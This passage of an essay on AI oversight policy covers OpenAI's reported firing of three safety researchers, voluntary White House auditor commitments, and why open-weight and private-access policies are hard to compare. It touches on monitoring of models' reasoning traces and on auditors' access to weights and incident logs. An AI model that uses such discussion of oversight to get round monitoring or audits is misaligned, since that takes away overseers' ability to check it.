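A dispute at OpenAI shows that such cooperation can be fragile. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the joint paper on monitoring reasoning traces. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

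OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

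Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules were. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which questions to ask. If employees now think they could be fired for talking honestly with a reviewer, reviewers with private access will learn less, even if the company's formal promises stay the same.

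Regular audits might reduce this dependence. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with the White House. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

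The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor hired by a company may worry about losing the contract, much as an invited reviewer may worry about not being invited again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law gives them a right to see a company's accounts. How useful the AI companies' auditors are will depend on whether they can see weights, reasoning traces and incident logs or only the documents a company has prepared for them.

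### No comparison group

Neither record can show which policy makes people safer. Measuring the effect of publishing weights would require two similar models, one published and one kept secret, and a way to trace the harm from each. Developers don't choose at random which models to publish, and they may hold back the ones they consider most dangerous. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss before its release to help decide whether to publish it. If published models cause little harm, this may be because they were weaker to begin with.

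Private access has a similar problem, because companies that invite reviewers may already be more careful than those that don't, and reviewers tend to examine systems that have already failed in public. A review may find many flaws because the model is unsafe or because the company is unusually open. The dates don't help much in identifying causes either. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported began in September 2026, but the offensive frameworks, better open models and resold access to closed ones were all spreading that year.

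Better records would allow at least rough comparisons. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, when they can find out, and how the attacker obtained it. Companies could also introduce outside audits at different times, so that researchers could compare companies that have them with companies that do not yet. But the six companies in the White House agreement all have the same deadline. The Chinese developers of many of the strongest open-weight models have not signed the agreement, but they differ from the six in too many other ways to serve as a control.
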